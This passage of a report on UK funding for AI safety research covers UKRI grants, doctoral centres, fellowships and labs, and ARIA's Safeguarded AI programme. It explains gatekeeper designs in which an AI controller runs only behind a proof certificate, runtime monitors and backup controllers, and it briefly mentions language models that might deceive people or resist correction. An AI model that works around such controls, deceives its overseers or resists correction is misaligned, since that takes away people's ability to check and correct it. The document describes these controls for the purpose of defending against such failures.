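EPSRC success rates have fallen as well. The council funded 38 per cent of research proposals in 2014–15, according to Bournemouth University's *EPSRC annual report and funding rates 2014 2015* (2015). Times Higher Education's *UK research council success rates fall as budgets tighten* (2023) reports a rate of 31 per cent in 2019–20, followed by 36, 30 and 26 per cent in the following three years.

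More recent figures cover all of UKRI, and businesses' applications to Innovate UK make up a large share of the total. UKRI reports an overall success rate of 27 per cent in 2023–24, 21 per cent in 2024–25 and 19 per cent in 2025–26. EPSRC's rate may have fallen too, but the UKRI average does not reliably indicate a computer scientist's chances of winning a grant.

EPSRC publishes the results of its own panels, but these leave out proposals that never reached a panel. The success rate among all applications can be much lower. In the delayed social science round, 20 per cent of the proposals that reached the panel won funding, compared with 9 per cent of all applications.

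The number of grants fell even faster than the success rate. UKRI made 3,567 awards in 2025–26, down 53 per cent from two years earlier, while the number of applications it assessed fell by about a third. It attributes the drop in awards partly to committing less money in advance, and partly to old programmes ending before new ones began. It also paused some calls in early 2026, including EPSRC programme grants in several fields. UKRI's *Pauses to funding opportunities* confirms that all the paused calls have reopened.

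If UKRI only delayed this spending, the number of awards should recover as the new programmes start. But a research group whose grant ended in 2025–26 had fewer chances to replace it and may have lost staff before the next round.

### Faster decisions and larger awards

UKRI plans to cut the median decision time to 90 days for applicant-led grants and 60 days for targeted ones by 2031. Its targets for April 2027 are 180 and 120 days. Coe and Salmon, in *UKRI’s new strategy*, doubted that UKRI would meet even the 2027 targets, because staff must spend time trying new methods before those methods save time.

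The most promising evidence comes from a trial of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, avoiding the search for outside reviewers. It cut the time from the deadline to a decision by between 53 and 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). Cuts of that size would meet the 2031 targets if the method worked as well for ordinary grants. However, applicants judge their competitors, and in a small field such as AI safety many of them would know each other.

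UKRI began introducing a wider set of changes in October 2026. Its staff will test rejecting some applications before expert review, which could save months but may be risky for unfamiliar ideas. It will also have an AI system assess past applications and compare the results with human decisions. Separately, EPSRC's mathematics team has started choosing some small grants partly at random. A lottery between proposals of similar quality saves reviewers from arguing over small differences and gives unusual ideas the same chance as conventional ones.

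In another October change, which may matter more to AI safety groups, UKRI intends to concentrate its money for government priorities, including most of its AI budget, on larger and longer awards. This would favour universities that can assemble a big consortium, as Southampton has done twice. A lecturer with one assistant would depend more on EPSRC's ordinary grants or on joining someone else's bid.

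### After the two programmes

RAi UK took over much of the TAS hub's role, with the same leader and several of the same universities. For 2026 it planned a conference on AI in critical national infrastructure and trials of responsible AI in local health services. UKRI has also supported safety research through doctoral centres and fellowships, and by running the expert review for AISI's Systemic Safety Grants.

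The next large sums will come from UKRI's new AI programme. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts UKRI's direct spending on AI at £1.6 billion over four years, more than 20 times the combined budgets of TAS and RAi UK. According to Computer Weekly's *UKRI sets out strategy to make UK an AI leader by 2031*, UKRI wants Britain to lead in explainable AI and in systems that keep a person involved in decisions, both of which could support safety research. It also wants Britain to lead in AI agents, sustainable models and computing on local devices.

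UKRI wants to approve detailed plans for its priority programmes by the end of December 2026 and has already begun to announce individual calls. UKRI's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities* lists a £5 million call for September 2026 to help scientists and engineers adopt AI in their own research, with a provisional maximum of £195,160 per award.

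## UKRI doctoral centres, fellowships and research labs

Besides project grants, UKRI funds people and institutions through doctoral centres, fellowships and, since June 2026, two AI research labs. This gives it less control over the subject of the research than a project grant, where it knows what work it is paying for. When UKRI approves a doctoral centre, for example, most of the students have yet to apply and nobody knows what they will study. Two of the doctoral centres concentrate on safety, but the newest fellowships and the labs are mainly for developing or using AI.

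### How a doctoral centre works

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a programme that a university runs with outside partners, as the University of York's *SAINTS CDT* explains. It recruits a group of PhD students each year and trains them together in one field. The students can compare methods, though each writes a separate thesis. A PhD student outside a centre may be the only person in the department who works on AI safety.

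Universities compete to host the centres. According to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, UKRI put £100 million into AI centres at 14 universities in its 2018 round, an average of about £7 million per university. More than 300 organisations joined as partners, including the NHS, AstraZeneca, Rolls-Royce and Google. Partners contributed another £78 million and the universities £23 million.

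UKRI expected the centres to train around 1,000 students over eight years, which works out at £100,000 of UKRI's money per student, or about £200,000 with the other contributions. An average New Investigator Award, which can pay for one postdoctoral researcher, costs EPSRC more than £300,000. Doctoral centres are therefore a cheap way to bring people into a field, although students take time to train and many will leave universities when they graduate. Some may do safety research at AI companies, which would still help the field but wouldn't add to the number of academics.

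### Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial

King's College London leads one of the centres from the 2018 round, on Safe and Trusted AI, with Imperial College London as its partner. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) defines a system as safe if its engineers can give some assurance about how it will behave, and as trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions.

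The centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules in a language that a computer can reason about. According to UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*, the two main advantages of this approach are that engineers can verify an explicit model and people can understand its explanations. For example, a warehouse robot might have a rule that it must never enter an aisle while a person is there. A checking program can search the moves that the robot's other instructions allow and find any that would break the rule. The robot can also tell a worker which rule made it stop.

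Language models are much harder to check in this way, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on written rules. UKRI announced the centre more than three years before ChatGPT's release, and its speciality now looks less central to AI safety. But symbolic methods can still help alongside a language model. For example, a model could propose a route for the warehouse robot, and a separate program could check the route against the rules before the robot moved.

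The centre's four-year PhD includes training in the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, according to King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019). Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 fully funded places for September 2022 on a mailing list. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI had welcomed five cohorts when it published *Training the next generation of experts*. If each cohort had 12 students, that would be 60 students, at a cost to UKRI of perhaps £6 million.

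The centre also has "aligned" students, who join its activities but are funded from elsewhere. "Aligned" refers to their connection with the centre, not to alignment research. UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now* offered at least four of these places at King's. Counting all the centre's students would therefore overstate the number UKRI has funded.

The students' research varies widely. Wenxi Wu wrote a paper on planning safe, quick movements for a robot. Matt MacDermott co-wrote the best paper at TARK 2023, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Lennart Wachowiak had a paper accepted at a conference on human-robot interaction, and Anna Gausen contributed to research by the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security and emerging technology, as the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI reported. Wu's paper is plainly about safety, but it is harder to say how much of the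 rest would count as safety research.

King's College London has since set up its own doctoral programme in safe, trusted and responsible AI, which it says builds on the success of the UKRI centre and gives more attention to the human and social side of the subject. If the programme lasts, training that began with UKRI funding will continue after the original grant ends.

### York's centre for AI safety

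UKRI held another competition for AI centres in 2023 and invited 32 groups to submit full proposals after a first round of panel meetings in April (UKRI, 2023). Ibrahim Habli at the University of York led one of the groups, which proposed a centre for the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems that use AI. York won the funding and calls the centre SAINTS.

The University of York says the first students started in the 2024–25 academic year. When it opened applications, it described SAINTS as Britain's "first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence" (University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023)). The centre at King's had already been training students in safe AI for several years, so the claim depends on the words "multidisciplinary" and "solely".

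"Lifelong" refers to the life of the AI system. Engineers usually collect evidence that a system is safe before anyone uses it, but the system and its surroundings can change later. For example, a hospital might buy software that predicts which patients are about to become seriously ill. If the hospital starts admitting older patients, or the supplier updates the software, the original tests may no longer show that the predictions are reliable. A student at York might study which changes should require the hospital to retest the software.

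York draws on philosophy, law, sociology and health sciences as well as AI and engineering. The university also covers safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. One place advertised in May 2025 was for a law graduate to study how the law should adapt to AI and what part it could play in regulation.

That advert, University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), gives the funding as £20,780. If this is a yearly payment for living costs, it would total about £83,000 over four years. UKRI's average of £100,000 per student from the 2018 round would then leave about £17,000 for tuition fees, equipment and travel.

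Both centres mainly teach students to produce evidence that a particular system is safe to use. A student at either could choose an alignment topic, such as whether a robot's written goal matches what its users want, but neither centre focuses on whether advanced language models might deceive people or resist correction.

### The Turing AI Fellowships

A fellowship pays for a researcher's time and usually for a small team. The government created the Turing AI Fellowships as a £46 million scheme to attract AI researchers to Britain and keep them there, then added £20 million. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists 30 fellows as of February 2025.

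Five of the 30 had projects whose titles were about making AI safe, robust or trustworthy:

| Fellow | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Safe and robust AI, through public challenges |
| Philip Torr | Oxford | Robust and trustworthy learning |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Cambridge | Robust AI that learns from data |
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | Trustworthy machine learning, including fairness and explainability |
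| Ivan Tyukin | King's College London | Resilient AI, including error correction and proofs of reliability |

A looser count would add Alison Noble at Oxford, whose research on medical imaging includes trustworthy AI, and Sebastian Stein at Southampton, who works on responsible AI. None of the 30 titles mentions alignment. Titles are only a rough guide, and the fellows may have changed direction since their awards, but clearly only a minority of the fellowships focused on safety.

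In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows, who share more than £39 million, or about £1.95 million each. Seventeen have "pioneer" fellowships, for researchers in other fields who want to use AI, and three have "global" fellowships, for AI researchers who move to Britain from abroad.

Someone with a background in core AI research could not apply for a pioneer fellowship. According to UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)*, the aim was for established researchers to learn enough about AI to use it on a problem in their own field, with help from an AI specialist. This excluded computer scientists who study how language models fail, so at most three of the 20 fellows can have come from AI safety research. A pioneer project may cost up to £2,187,500 over three years, of which UKRI pays its usual 80 per cent, or £1.75 million.

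UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* were more open to safety researchers. They offered up to £4.5 million over as many as five years, and applicants had to propose new AI techniques, models or theory. A new method for explaining why a model gives a certain answer could qualify, but a plan to test existing products for known faults probably would not. All projects had to use trustworthy and socially responsible approaches, though a fellow could meet this condition while studying something other than safety.

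UKRI originally planned for up to 12 pioneers and up to five global fellows, but it ended up with more people applying AI and fewer advancing it. The UK government launched the global scheme with £25 million, but three fellows can receive at most £13.5 million. That leaves at least £25.5 million, about two-thirds of the announced total, for the pioneers.

At least one of the new projects could contribute to AI safety. Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for detecting extremely rare events. Such methods might also help engineers find rare faults in other systems. Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's will use AI to improve measurements of neutrinos, particles that could help inspectors monitor nuclear reactors. His project could make reactors safer, but it is not AI safety research.

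### The labs at UCL and Oxford

In June 2026 UKRI announced two AI research labs, led by University College London (UCL) and the University of Oxford. EPSRC had planned to spend £40 million on one lab but decided to spend up to £60 million on two. Each receives about £8 million at first. The remaining £44 million or so depends on an assessment of the labs' progress and plans in autumn 2026.

Researchers at UCL's lab, SOFAIR (Science of Fundamental AI Research), want to build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, so that a small business or a school would not need to rent a large company's model. David Barber leads the lab and also led UCL's doctoral centre from the 2018 round. Jakob Foerster leads Oxford's BOLD lab, which is looking for ways to train AI without huge, centralised data centres.

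EPSRC gave the labs three broad questions: how AI works, how it learns, and how it can become more open, efficient and useful to the UK. Safety is not a separate question, but both leaders mentioned related problems. Barber pointed out that current systems often give inaccurate answers and hoped that new designs would help. Foerster wanted AI to be "better aligned with human needs" as well as more efficient. These are reasonable aims for a capability lab and could lead to safer models, but an accurate, efficient model can still help someone plan a cyberattack.

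The labs' success could both help and harm safety. Academics can study a model's internal calculations only if they have access to them, and open-source models would make that access much easier to get. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards. New training methods could also make it harder for governments to monitor the training of dangerous models. A government can start by looking for large data centres, but this would be less effective if developers no longer needed them.

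The government's main reasons for funding the labs were economic. Narayan, the AI minister, said they would make AI cheaper and easier for businesses and public services to adopt, and would reduce Britain's reliance on others. SES, a group that includes some of the universities involved, also expects the money to attract researchers and help Britain's AI sector grow (*£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*).

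Each lab must spend £2 million on at least ten doctoral students. That is up to £200,000 per student, twice what UKRI contributed on average in the 2018 round. Some of these students may choose to work on safety, but the labs have a different purpose.

### Safety's share of UKRI's AI strategy

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026. According to the OECD, AI is UKRI's largest area of targeted investment for 2026 to 2030. UKRI has set aside £1,584 million for it, slightly more than the £1,508 million for life sciences.

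One of the strategy's six priorities is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". By 2031, UKRI wants regulated industries to be using AI systems that experts have shown to be safe, fair and accountable. It also wants better evidence for regulators and a leading role for Britain in setting global standards. To achieve these aims, it plans to support technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias, and social research on how organisations can use AI responsibly.

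Alignment appears once in the strategy, in the foreword by Charlotte Deane, who heads both EPSRC and UKRI's AI programme. She lists it with environmental impact, malicious use and regulation as issues UKRI must take into account. The strategy has no separate aim for alignment research, and most of its proposals under responsible AI are closer to assurance.

UKRI has not divided the budget between the six priorities. The sums it and the government have announced for particular purposes give some idea of the balance, although they may not all come from the £1,584 million:

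| Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Up to £250m |
| AI for scientific research | Up to £137m |
| UCL and Oxford labs | Up to £60m |
| Turing AI Fellows, 2026 | More than £39m |
| One-year projects to adopt AI in science and engineering | £5m |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | No separate figure |

The £137 million is for a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which UKRI will help deliver (UK government). That sum is almost four times RAi UK's whole budget. Even UKRI's small adoption call, which closed on 1 December 2026, has as much money as AISI's Challenge Fund.

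Some safety research will come under other priorities. UKRI counts explainable AI as new technology, for example, and assured AI for defence as part of adoption. It also intends to require responsible development in some of the AI projects it funds. This could prevent harm if, say, a team of chemists had to check its software for dangerous errors before sharing it. But such a requirement would not necessarily produce methods that others could use, so it is a weak substitute for research on safety itself.

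Another £35 million for a successor to RAi UK would be about 2 per cent of UKRI's AI budget. Dividing the budget equally between the six priorities would give responsible AI £264 million, or 17 per cent, but the sums announced so far give little reason to expect this. The budget is so large that even 5 per cent would be £79 million, about twice the announced total of AISI's three grant schemes.

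## ARIA's Safeguarded AI grants for theory, tools and social questions

ARIA has put £59 million behind a single approach to AI safety, while UKRI divides its AI safety money between many. ARIA began the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 so that engineers could prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely, much as they can calculate whether a bridge will carry a given load. David Dalrymple, the programme director who designed it, wanted to develop the mathematics, build the software and then use both to control something valuable, such as an electricity grid.

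ARIA has since cancelled part of this plan and turned towards cybersecurity, but it went ahead with grants for theory, tools and social questions. UK universities won about two-thirds of the theory money and a much smaller share of the rest.

### The original plan

Developers mostly look for dangers in an AI model by asking it a fixed set of test questions or having skilled people try to provoke harmful answers. Dalrymple (2024) pointed out in *Safeguarded AI* that both methods can find faults but give little confidence that none remain, because nobody can try every input. Dalrymple wanted guarantees that cover every situation within a defined range, including untested ones.

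Such a guarantee has three components, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

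Writing all this by hand would take too long for most real systems, so Dalrymple planned to use AI for much of the work:

1. Experts in the field, with help from AI, write the world model and the specification, and people audit both.
2. Engineers train an AI controller to do the job.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes the proof out as a certificate.
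4. A small, simple program checks the certificate. Engineers use the controller only if the certificate passes.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI system that finds it. Similarly, a sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the answer in a minute without trusting the person who solved it.

### A power-grid example

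Suppose a company wants an AI controller to run a large battery on a small island. The battery must keep the island's grid close to 50 hertz (Hz), the frequency that British electrical equipment needs. Let *x* be the difference between the actual frequency and 50 Hz.

In the world model, the difference *x* becomes *x* + *u* + *d* each second, where *u* is the battery's correction and *d* is a disturbance, such as a factory switching on its machines. The engineers believe that *d* always lies between −0.05 and 0.05 Hz.

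The specification is that *x* must never go above 0.5 Hz or below −0.5 Hz.

The controller is a neural network, a program that learns from data instead of following written rules. Suppose analysis of the network shows that whenever *x* is within 0.2 Hz of zero, the battery removes at least 40 per cent of the difference and never overshoots.

The certificate can then be very short. It is the range from −0.2 to 0.2 Hz, and the checking program has to confirm three facts about it:

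- The grid starts inside the range.
- The whole range is within the 0.5 Hz limit.
- One step cannot take the grid out of the range. From the edge, the battery leaves at most 60 per cent of 0.2, which is 0.12, and the worst disturbance brings this to 0.17.

Every second therefore starts and ends inside the range, so the frequency stays safe however long the battery runs. The program only has to check a single step to cover an unlimited number of possible futures.

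A real grid has many more variables, and some of its faults are rare but very large. Dalrymple therefore expected many certificates to limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. They would typically show that if condition A holds now, the probability of outcome B at a later time lies within a stated range. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Without that condition, the controller could fail the specification because of accidents it did not cause.

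Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. A convincing demonstration might persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified model of their incentives, they could rationally agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and gatekeepers provided more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

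ARIA divided the programme into numbered technical areas (TAs). TA1 covered shared languages and software, TA2 covered machine learning and TA3 covered applications. TA1 had four parts: theory, software, interfaces and social questions.

### The theory grants

The theory teams, in TA1.1, had to define a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates. Grid engineers and epidemiologists describe their systems differently, but the systems affect each other. A lockdown, for example, changes electricity demand. ARIA wanted the teams to produce one joint document, about as long as a dissertation, defining languages for both people and AI systems to use.

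The call opened in April 2024. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) gives a first-year budget of up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards. ARIA exceeded both the budget and the number of awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, 13 of them led by UK universities. The others belong to independent researchers, small companies, research institutes, and universities in Italy and Estonia.

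ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024), a quarterly list of awards over £25,000, includes 12 of the 13 university grants. The following quarter's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) includes the remaining one, UCL's second grant. The lists give only the university and the sum, so the table matches their entries to the project leaders.

| University | Leader and subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Sam Staton: categorical probability | £682,304 |
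| Birmingham | Mirco Giacobbe: supermartingale certificates | £596,349 |
| York | Radu Calinescu: modelling and verifying systems that involve chance | £306,617 |
| UCL (two grants) | Fabio Zanasi: diagrams for probabilistic processes; Alexandra Silva: reasoning about randomised systems | £288,733 and £259,273 |
| Strathclyde | Robert Atkey, with Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Southampton and Heriot-Watt: logic for verified machine learning | £257,391 |
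| Oxford | Alessandro Abate: certifying AI agents | £243,317 |
| Sussex | Fernando Rosas: world models at several scales | £230,434 |
| Kent | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard: analysing probabilistic programs | £225,508 |
| Edinburgh | Ohad Kammar: the programme's core representation | £225,169 |
| Bristol | Alex Kavvos: event structures as world models | £136,977 |
| Manchester | Nicola Gambino: a unified meaning for the programme's languages | £97,228 |
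| Oxford | Nobuko Yoshida: protocols for autonomous processes | £89,484 |

The 13 grants total £3.64 million, with a median of £243,317. Staton's grant lasts 24 months and the others last 12 months. ARIA lists Yoshida's grant twice with the same date, which is almost certainly a mistake, since Oxford announced only three projects. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives slightly different sums for two of them, £234,000 for Abate and £85,000 for Yoshida.

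ARIA signed nine other awards at about the same time, together worth £1.9 million. They bring the theory total to £5.5 million, more than one and a half times what the call had offered.

ARIA also signed 12 of the 13 university grants within four months of the deadline, whereas UKRI typically takes more than six months just to decide on applicant-led research. The median theory grant paid about twice as much per year as an average EPSRC New Investigator Award. But a university may struggle to recruit a good researcher to a one-year post, so short grants suit groups that already employ the right people.

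Dalrymple expected the theory teams to change course every few months if necessary, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. Several projects lasted beyond their first year, and in September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed at least six of the 13 university projects as active, including Staton's, Abate's and Giacobbe's. The table shows the original sums, so it may understate what these universities have received if ARIA later raised their grants. By May 2026 ARIA had raised the theory grant of Topos Research UK, a research institute, from £475,116 to £1.9 million, according to its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026).

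### Certificates and probability

Abate's project is about finding certificates for AI agents. The best-known type of certificate is the Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step, the system must settle where the number is lowest. In the battery example without disturbances, the square of *x* is a Lyapunov function. The battery leaves at most 60 per cent of the difference each second, so the square falls to at most 36 per cent of its previous value.

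Nobody could guess such a function for a grid with thousands of variables, but researchers can train a neural network to act as the function. In a common version, a checking program looks for a state in which the number rises when it should fall. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train the network again. If it proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate. In the programme's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls these networks neural certificates and considers them promising for systems where a conventional proof may be out of reach.

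Giacobbe's project uses supermartingales, which apply the same idea to systems that involve chance. A supermartingale is a quantity that does not rise on average, such as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000, whatever the betting strategy.

To apply this to safety, researchers look for a function *V* that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value after the next step no higher than its present value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most *V*'s starting value. If a grid starts in a state where *V* is 0.001, the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the grid runs.

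This type of certificate shows that something bad will probably never happen. Engineers also need to show that required events will happen, for instance that power always returns after a fault. They can write such requirements in temporal logic, a precise language for describing the order and timing of events. Giacobbe's team works on supermartingale certificates for requirements written in this language.

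Staton's project is about building large models from smaller ones. Suppose a weather model gives a 20 per cent chance of a cold day, and a power line model gives a 10 per cent chance of an overload on a cold day and a 1 per cent chance on any other day. Together they give an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 2.8 per cent. Staton uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that gives general rules for combining models in this way. Such rules could let engineers replace the weather model without rebuilding the power line model.

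Combining models is harder when some of the uncertainty has no agreed probability. For example, a guard might choose at random between two power lines, one of which a saboteur will attack. Half the attacks fail if the saboteur has to choose before the guard does, but all of them succeed if the saboteur can see which line is guarded. A modelling language therefore has to record who knows what, and when. Dalrymple included the problem of combining this kind of uncertainty with known probabilities in an early list of questions for the theory teams.

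### Software and interfaces

TA1.2 was for the software that would turn the theory into a working system, and TA1.3 was for the interfaces through which people would use it. The software had to store world models, track changes to them and check certificates. The interfaces had to help people such as grid engineers, who may know little formal logic, write a specification, see examples of what it allows and correct it.

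ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams. Software projects would last 27 months and interface projects 30, with a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. By then, the software teams had to have worked out in detail what the theorists needed, and the interface teams had to have designed and tested a few interfaces. ARIA could expand a successful project and close one that had no viable way forward.

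Academics could apply, but ARIA was mainly looking for software developers. It also ruled out "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees". A university group that tested language models for deception would have had little chance of getting a grant.

Most of the money went to companies and research institutes. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September does not name the technical areas, but five of its contracts, worth £12.8 million in total, fit the call: £4.0 million for Obsidian Systems, £3.2 million for Ink & Switch, £3.0 million for HASH, and £2.6 million in total for Topos Research UK and its American sister institute. Two other awards from that summer, £759,728 for UCL and £574,961 for the company Adjoint Labs, would raise the total to almost exactly £14.2 million, so UCL's grant was probably for this area too.

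The companies' share has since grown. After cancelling its machine-learning area, ARIA moved £18 million into tools. In April 2026 it added £1.7 million to Ink & Switch's contract and £5.7 million to an older HASH contract under the programme. The HASH increase alone is larger than all 13 university theory grants combined.

### Who decides what is safe

TA1.4 was for research on how people should make decisions that a proof cannot settle. For example, a proof can show that a controller keeps the risk of a blackout below 1 in 1,000 a year, but not whether that risk is acceptable or whether a hospital should keep its power at the expense of a nearby town.

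Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £3.4 million, to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA invited economists, lawyers, political scientists and other social scientists to apply. It suggested research on how large groups can discuss and agree on a specification, and on mathematical rules for a fair compromise when they cannot agree. It also wanted ideas for governing the organisations that develop gatekeepers, because those organisations might otherwise not take full account of risks to other people.

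The largest award that fits the call is £1,150,801 to the University of Warwick, for 16 months from May 2025. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for that quarter also lists £849,988 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and £497,156 for the forecasting organisation Metaculus. The previous quarter's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists £299,367 for the Meaning Alignment Institute and £152,625 for the Centre for Future Generations. If all five awards belong to TA1.4, they account for £2.95 million of the £3.4 million.

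### Seed grants

ARIA also offers small "seed" grants for ideas related to a programme but outside its plan. In early 2025 it invited proposals on mathematics for safe AI, with up to £500,000 per project and £5 million in total.

Three UK universities won four of these grants. Oxford received two, one of £499,642 for 12 months and one of £87,889 for 18 months. Manchester received £496,798 for 18 months, and Glasgow received £478,404 for 24 months. The other winners included Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, which received £499,977 for six months.

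A seed grant can lead to much more money. The American software company Galois started with an eight-month contract for £177,006. In June 2026 ARIA extended the contract by more than two years and raised its value to £3.4 million.

The table shows the universities' share of each type of award, based on the awards' original values. The figures for TA1.2 to TA1.4 are based on the assumption that ARIA made the awards described above under those calls.

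| Area | Offered | Awarded | To UK universities | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | £3.5m for the first year | £5.5m | £3.64m | 66% |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 Software and interfaces | £14.2m | £14.2m | £0.76m | 5% |
| TA1.4 Social questions | £3.4m | £2.95m | £1.15m | 39% |
| Seed grants, June to September 2025 | £5m | £4.4m | £1.56m | 35% |
| Total | | £27.0m | £7.1m | 26% |

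Edinburgh also received £283,061 under the programme, for three years from June 2025. ARIA's list does not link that grant to a technical area, so it is not in the table.

Universities did best where ARIA wanted new mathematics and worst where it wanted professional software. This division of labour is sensible, since few academic departments can maintain a large software product, but it means the headline figure of £59 million greatly overstates the programme's value to universities.

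### Can anyone specify safety?

The main objection to the programme is that nobody can define mathematically what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Grid engineers can at least measure frequency and voltage, but a company that wants an AI assistant never to manipulate its users has no agreed way to measure manipulation. The company's world model would also have to describe how people form beliefs.

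Even for a grid, a sound proof doesn't guarantee safety if the world model is wrong. In the battery example, suppose the engineers assume that disturbances reach at most 0.05 Hz, when they can really reach 0.25 Hz. The certificate still passes, because the program checks it only against the world model. But three large disturbances in a row could take the frequency from 0.2 Hz off target to 0.37, then 0.47, then 0.53, which is over the limit.

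Dalrymple expected this objection and designed TA1 to answer it with a working tool. Experts who are not mathematicians would use it to describe their own systems, with AI doing most of the drafting. This would make specifications much quicker to write, but not necessarily correct. Ammann, who now directs the programme, acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, safety depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. A mistake on one page of a very long specification could be easy to miss.

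The programme deals with errors in the world model by making the model cautious. For example, the engineers could allow for disturbances of up to 0.15 Hz. If the network behaves in the same way further from zero, a wider range of −0.4 to 0.4 Hz then works as a certificate, because 60 per cent of 0.4 is 0.24, and adding 0.15 gives 0.39, which is still within the range. However, if they allowed for 0.25 Hz, the range would have to extend beyond 0.6 Hz, which is outside the safety limit, and this controller would fail. If the world model allowed for every possible disturbance, every useful controller might fail.

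Dalrymple also wanted software to monitor the system in use. The software would alert the operators if the data stopped matching the world model, and a simpler backup controller could take over whenever the main one failed its safety check. This is a valuable second defence, but it works only if the sensors measure the right things and the warning comes early enough. In the battery example, the operators would have less than three seconds to respond.

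Dalrymple's most convincing reply was to limit applications to fields that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small errors do not quickly make predictions useless. Electricity grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks may qualify. These systems are difficult mainly because they have so many parts, and AI could help with that.

This reply makes the programme more realistic but narrower. It gives good reason to think that engineers could one day certify an AI controller for a grid, but much less reason to expect a similar proof for a general-purpose assistant, which talks to millions of people about any subject and has no agreed specification to meet.

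## ARIA's cancelled plans and its turn to cybersecurity

ARIA set aside £18 million of the £59 million Safeguarded AI budget to develop AI that could help model complex systems and prove them safe. It also paid nine teams to prepare to apply the results in fields such as energy and healthcare. It cancelled the £18 million award in 2025, before choosing a recipient, and dropped the second stage of the applications work in early 2026. It has since put £22 million into eight projects on proving that software and hardware are secure.

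### The £18 million award

ARIA's theory and software teams were to provide languages and tools for describing a system and checking proofs about it. Somebody then had to train AI models to use the tools. Dalrymple planned to give the whole job to one non-profit organisation for two years, starting around the end of 2025. The organisation would adapt a leading AI model to do four things:

- help experts write a mathematical world model
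- draw consistent conclusions from the world model
- verify that a proposed action or plan is safe
- train a controller for the task, with a more cautious backup for when verification fails

Neither universities nor companies could host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. The finished AI could be dangerous if misused. A model that could plan the safe running of a power grid, for example, might also work out how to bring it down. ARIA therefore wanted excellent cybersecurity and a board whose only duty was to ensure the technology served humanity. A university could still take part by creating a separate non-profit, alone or with partners. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, as an example.

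The competition had two stages. In April 2025 ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. Other teams could enter the second stage without this money. The final application would be 30 to 50 pages long and cover the organisation's legal structure, board, security and recruitment as well as its research. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning ARIA's award. ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

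### The decision to stop

Final applications were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they should stop the competition at once. Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Dalrymple described the conversation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. If ARIA kept to its deadline, the decision was made in September or earlier.

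Dalrymple's main reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, also indicated rapid progress. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed, whether or not ARIA funded them. A dedicated team might have spent two years and £18 million on something that AI companies were about to sell to everyone.

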